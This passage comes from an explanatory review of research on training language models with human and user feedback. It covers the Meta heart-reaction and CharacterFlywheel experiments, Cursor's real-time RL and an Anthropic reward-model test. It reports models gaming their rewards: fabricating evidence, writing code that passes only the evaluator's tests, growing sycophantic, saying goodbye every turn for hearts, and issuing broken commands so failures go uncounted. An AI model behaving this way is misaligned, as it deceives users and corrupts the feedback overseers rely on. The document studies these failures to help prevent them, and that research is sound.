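| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgements | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators seemed to be trying at least as hard, since those who checked programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

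The trained question-answering models made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

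When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models were correct more often and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and evaluators with more time or expertise might be harder to mislead.

A possible remedy is to give evaluators assistants that write tests, point out errors or argue for the other answer. In the programming task, an assistant that wrote harder tests would probably have exposed many of the faulty programs. But Wen and colleagues note that most research on such assistants has not tested them on subtle errors that mislead people.

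AI assistants and judges can also have biases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI judge score answers by values such as empathy and supportiveness, and trained a small model on the scores. After 1,000 training steps, the model agreed with users inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained with scoring rules that de-emphasized these values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. Values chosen at random could make inappropriate agreement more or less frequent.

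### When judging later helps

Waiting for the results of an action helps most when the judge could not see what the agent did. A traveller whose booking failed will eventually find out, and can then give the chatbot a bad rating. Liang and colleagues trained a model on feedback from simulated customers who had seen the results of a purchase. The benefit extended beyond shopping to general tests of truthfulness, where a model trained on customers' immediate reactions did worse than before training.

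Later feedback is less useful if the action has changed the judge's beliefs. *Who's in Charge?* examined ratings of conversations in which Claude appeared to have already influenced the user. Ratings were much lower than average when users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, but higher than average when users had come to believe something false, such as a conspiracy theory. Most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them and expressed no regret, so they would probably approve again if asked later. Someone who had not taken part in the conversation could better judge whether the belief was true.

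Such cases were very rare, and the researchers could identify them only when a user revealed the effect in the same conversation. Users who realised their mistake after leaving the chat do not appear in the data.

### Deployed models that learn from their users

Developers now train some deployed models on users' reactions, usually together with other rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with Meta's AI chatbot. Users could respond to a message with a heart, called a Love Reaction, and did so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these reactions and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

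In a live test, giving the predicted reactions a weight of 0.1 increased Love Reactions by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 increased them by 28%. The model's tone became more cheerful, but its helpfulness score fell by 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one. Its safety score also fell.

Users often leave a heart (a Love Reaction) at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. With the higher weight on Love Reactions, the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes said goodbye on every turn to users who had typed gibberish. This happened even though training penalized moving away from the original model. Han and colleagues found that lowering the weight limited the problem.

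Users rarely love a refusal, so the reward model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. Removing unsafe examples from its training data reduced this bias only slightly, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward instead.

Meta has also trained AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger with the explicit aim of increasing engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. But the main reward came from trained annotators, because the researchers found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering. After trying several user signals, they settled on predicting whether a user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up, and used these predictions to select answers for further training. They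 say that how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning is still an open question.

Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its coding model much more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes turning users' responses into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a live test, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The first measure is a form of hindsight feedback, because the user has had time to find out whether the edit works.

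Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad feedback. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model called a tool with an invalid command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts could not count against it. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

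Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder, because they are trying to get something done and will notice if the model fails. This argument is more convincing for code that must run than for advice or emotional support, where users may never learn that an answer was wrong. In Meta's experiment, Love Reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

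### With or without a reward model

Removing the separate reward model does not solve the problem, because the bias is already in the feedback. The model that Williams and colleagues trained with KTO still learned to deceive users, and Liang and colleagues saw the same gap between satisfaction and outcomes with DPO.

A separate reward model can add errors of its own. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye on every turn because the reward model had associated farewells with hearts and training exploited the association, presumably not because users liked the goodbyes.

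However, developers can test a reward model before training with it, and can combine it with other rewards or subtract a penalty from its scores. *Who's in Charge?* reports such a test of a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited answers likely to disempower the user, and kept the 360 that drew such answers most often in a trial. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and the researchers selected among them by reward. Selecting more strongly for high reward barely changed the share of disempowering answers. The reward model was therefore less biased towards such answers than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, but it did little to discourage them. With DPO or KTO, developers can check the feedback before training, but can get the scores it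 implies only after they have trained the model.
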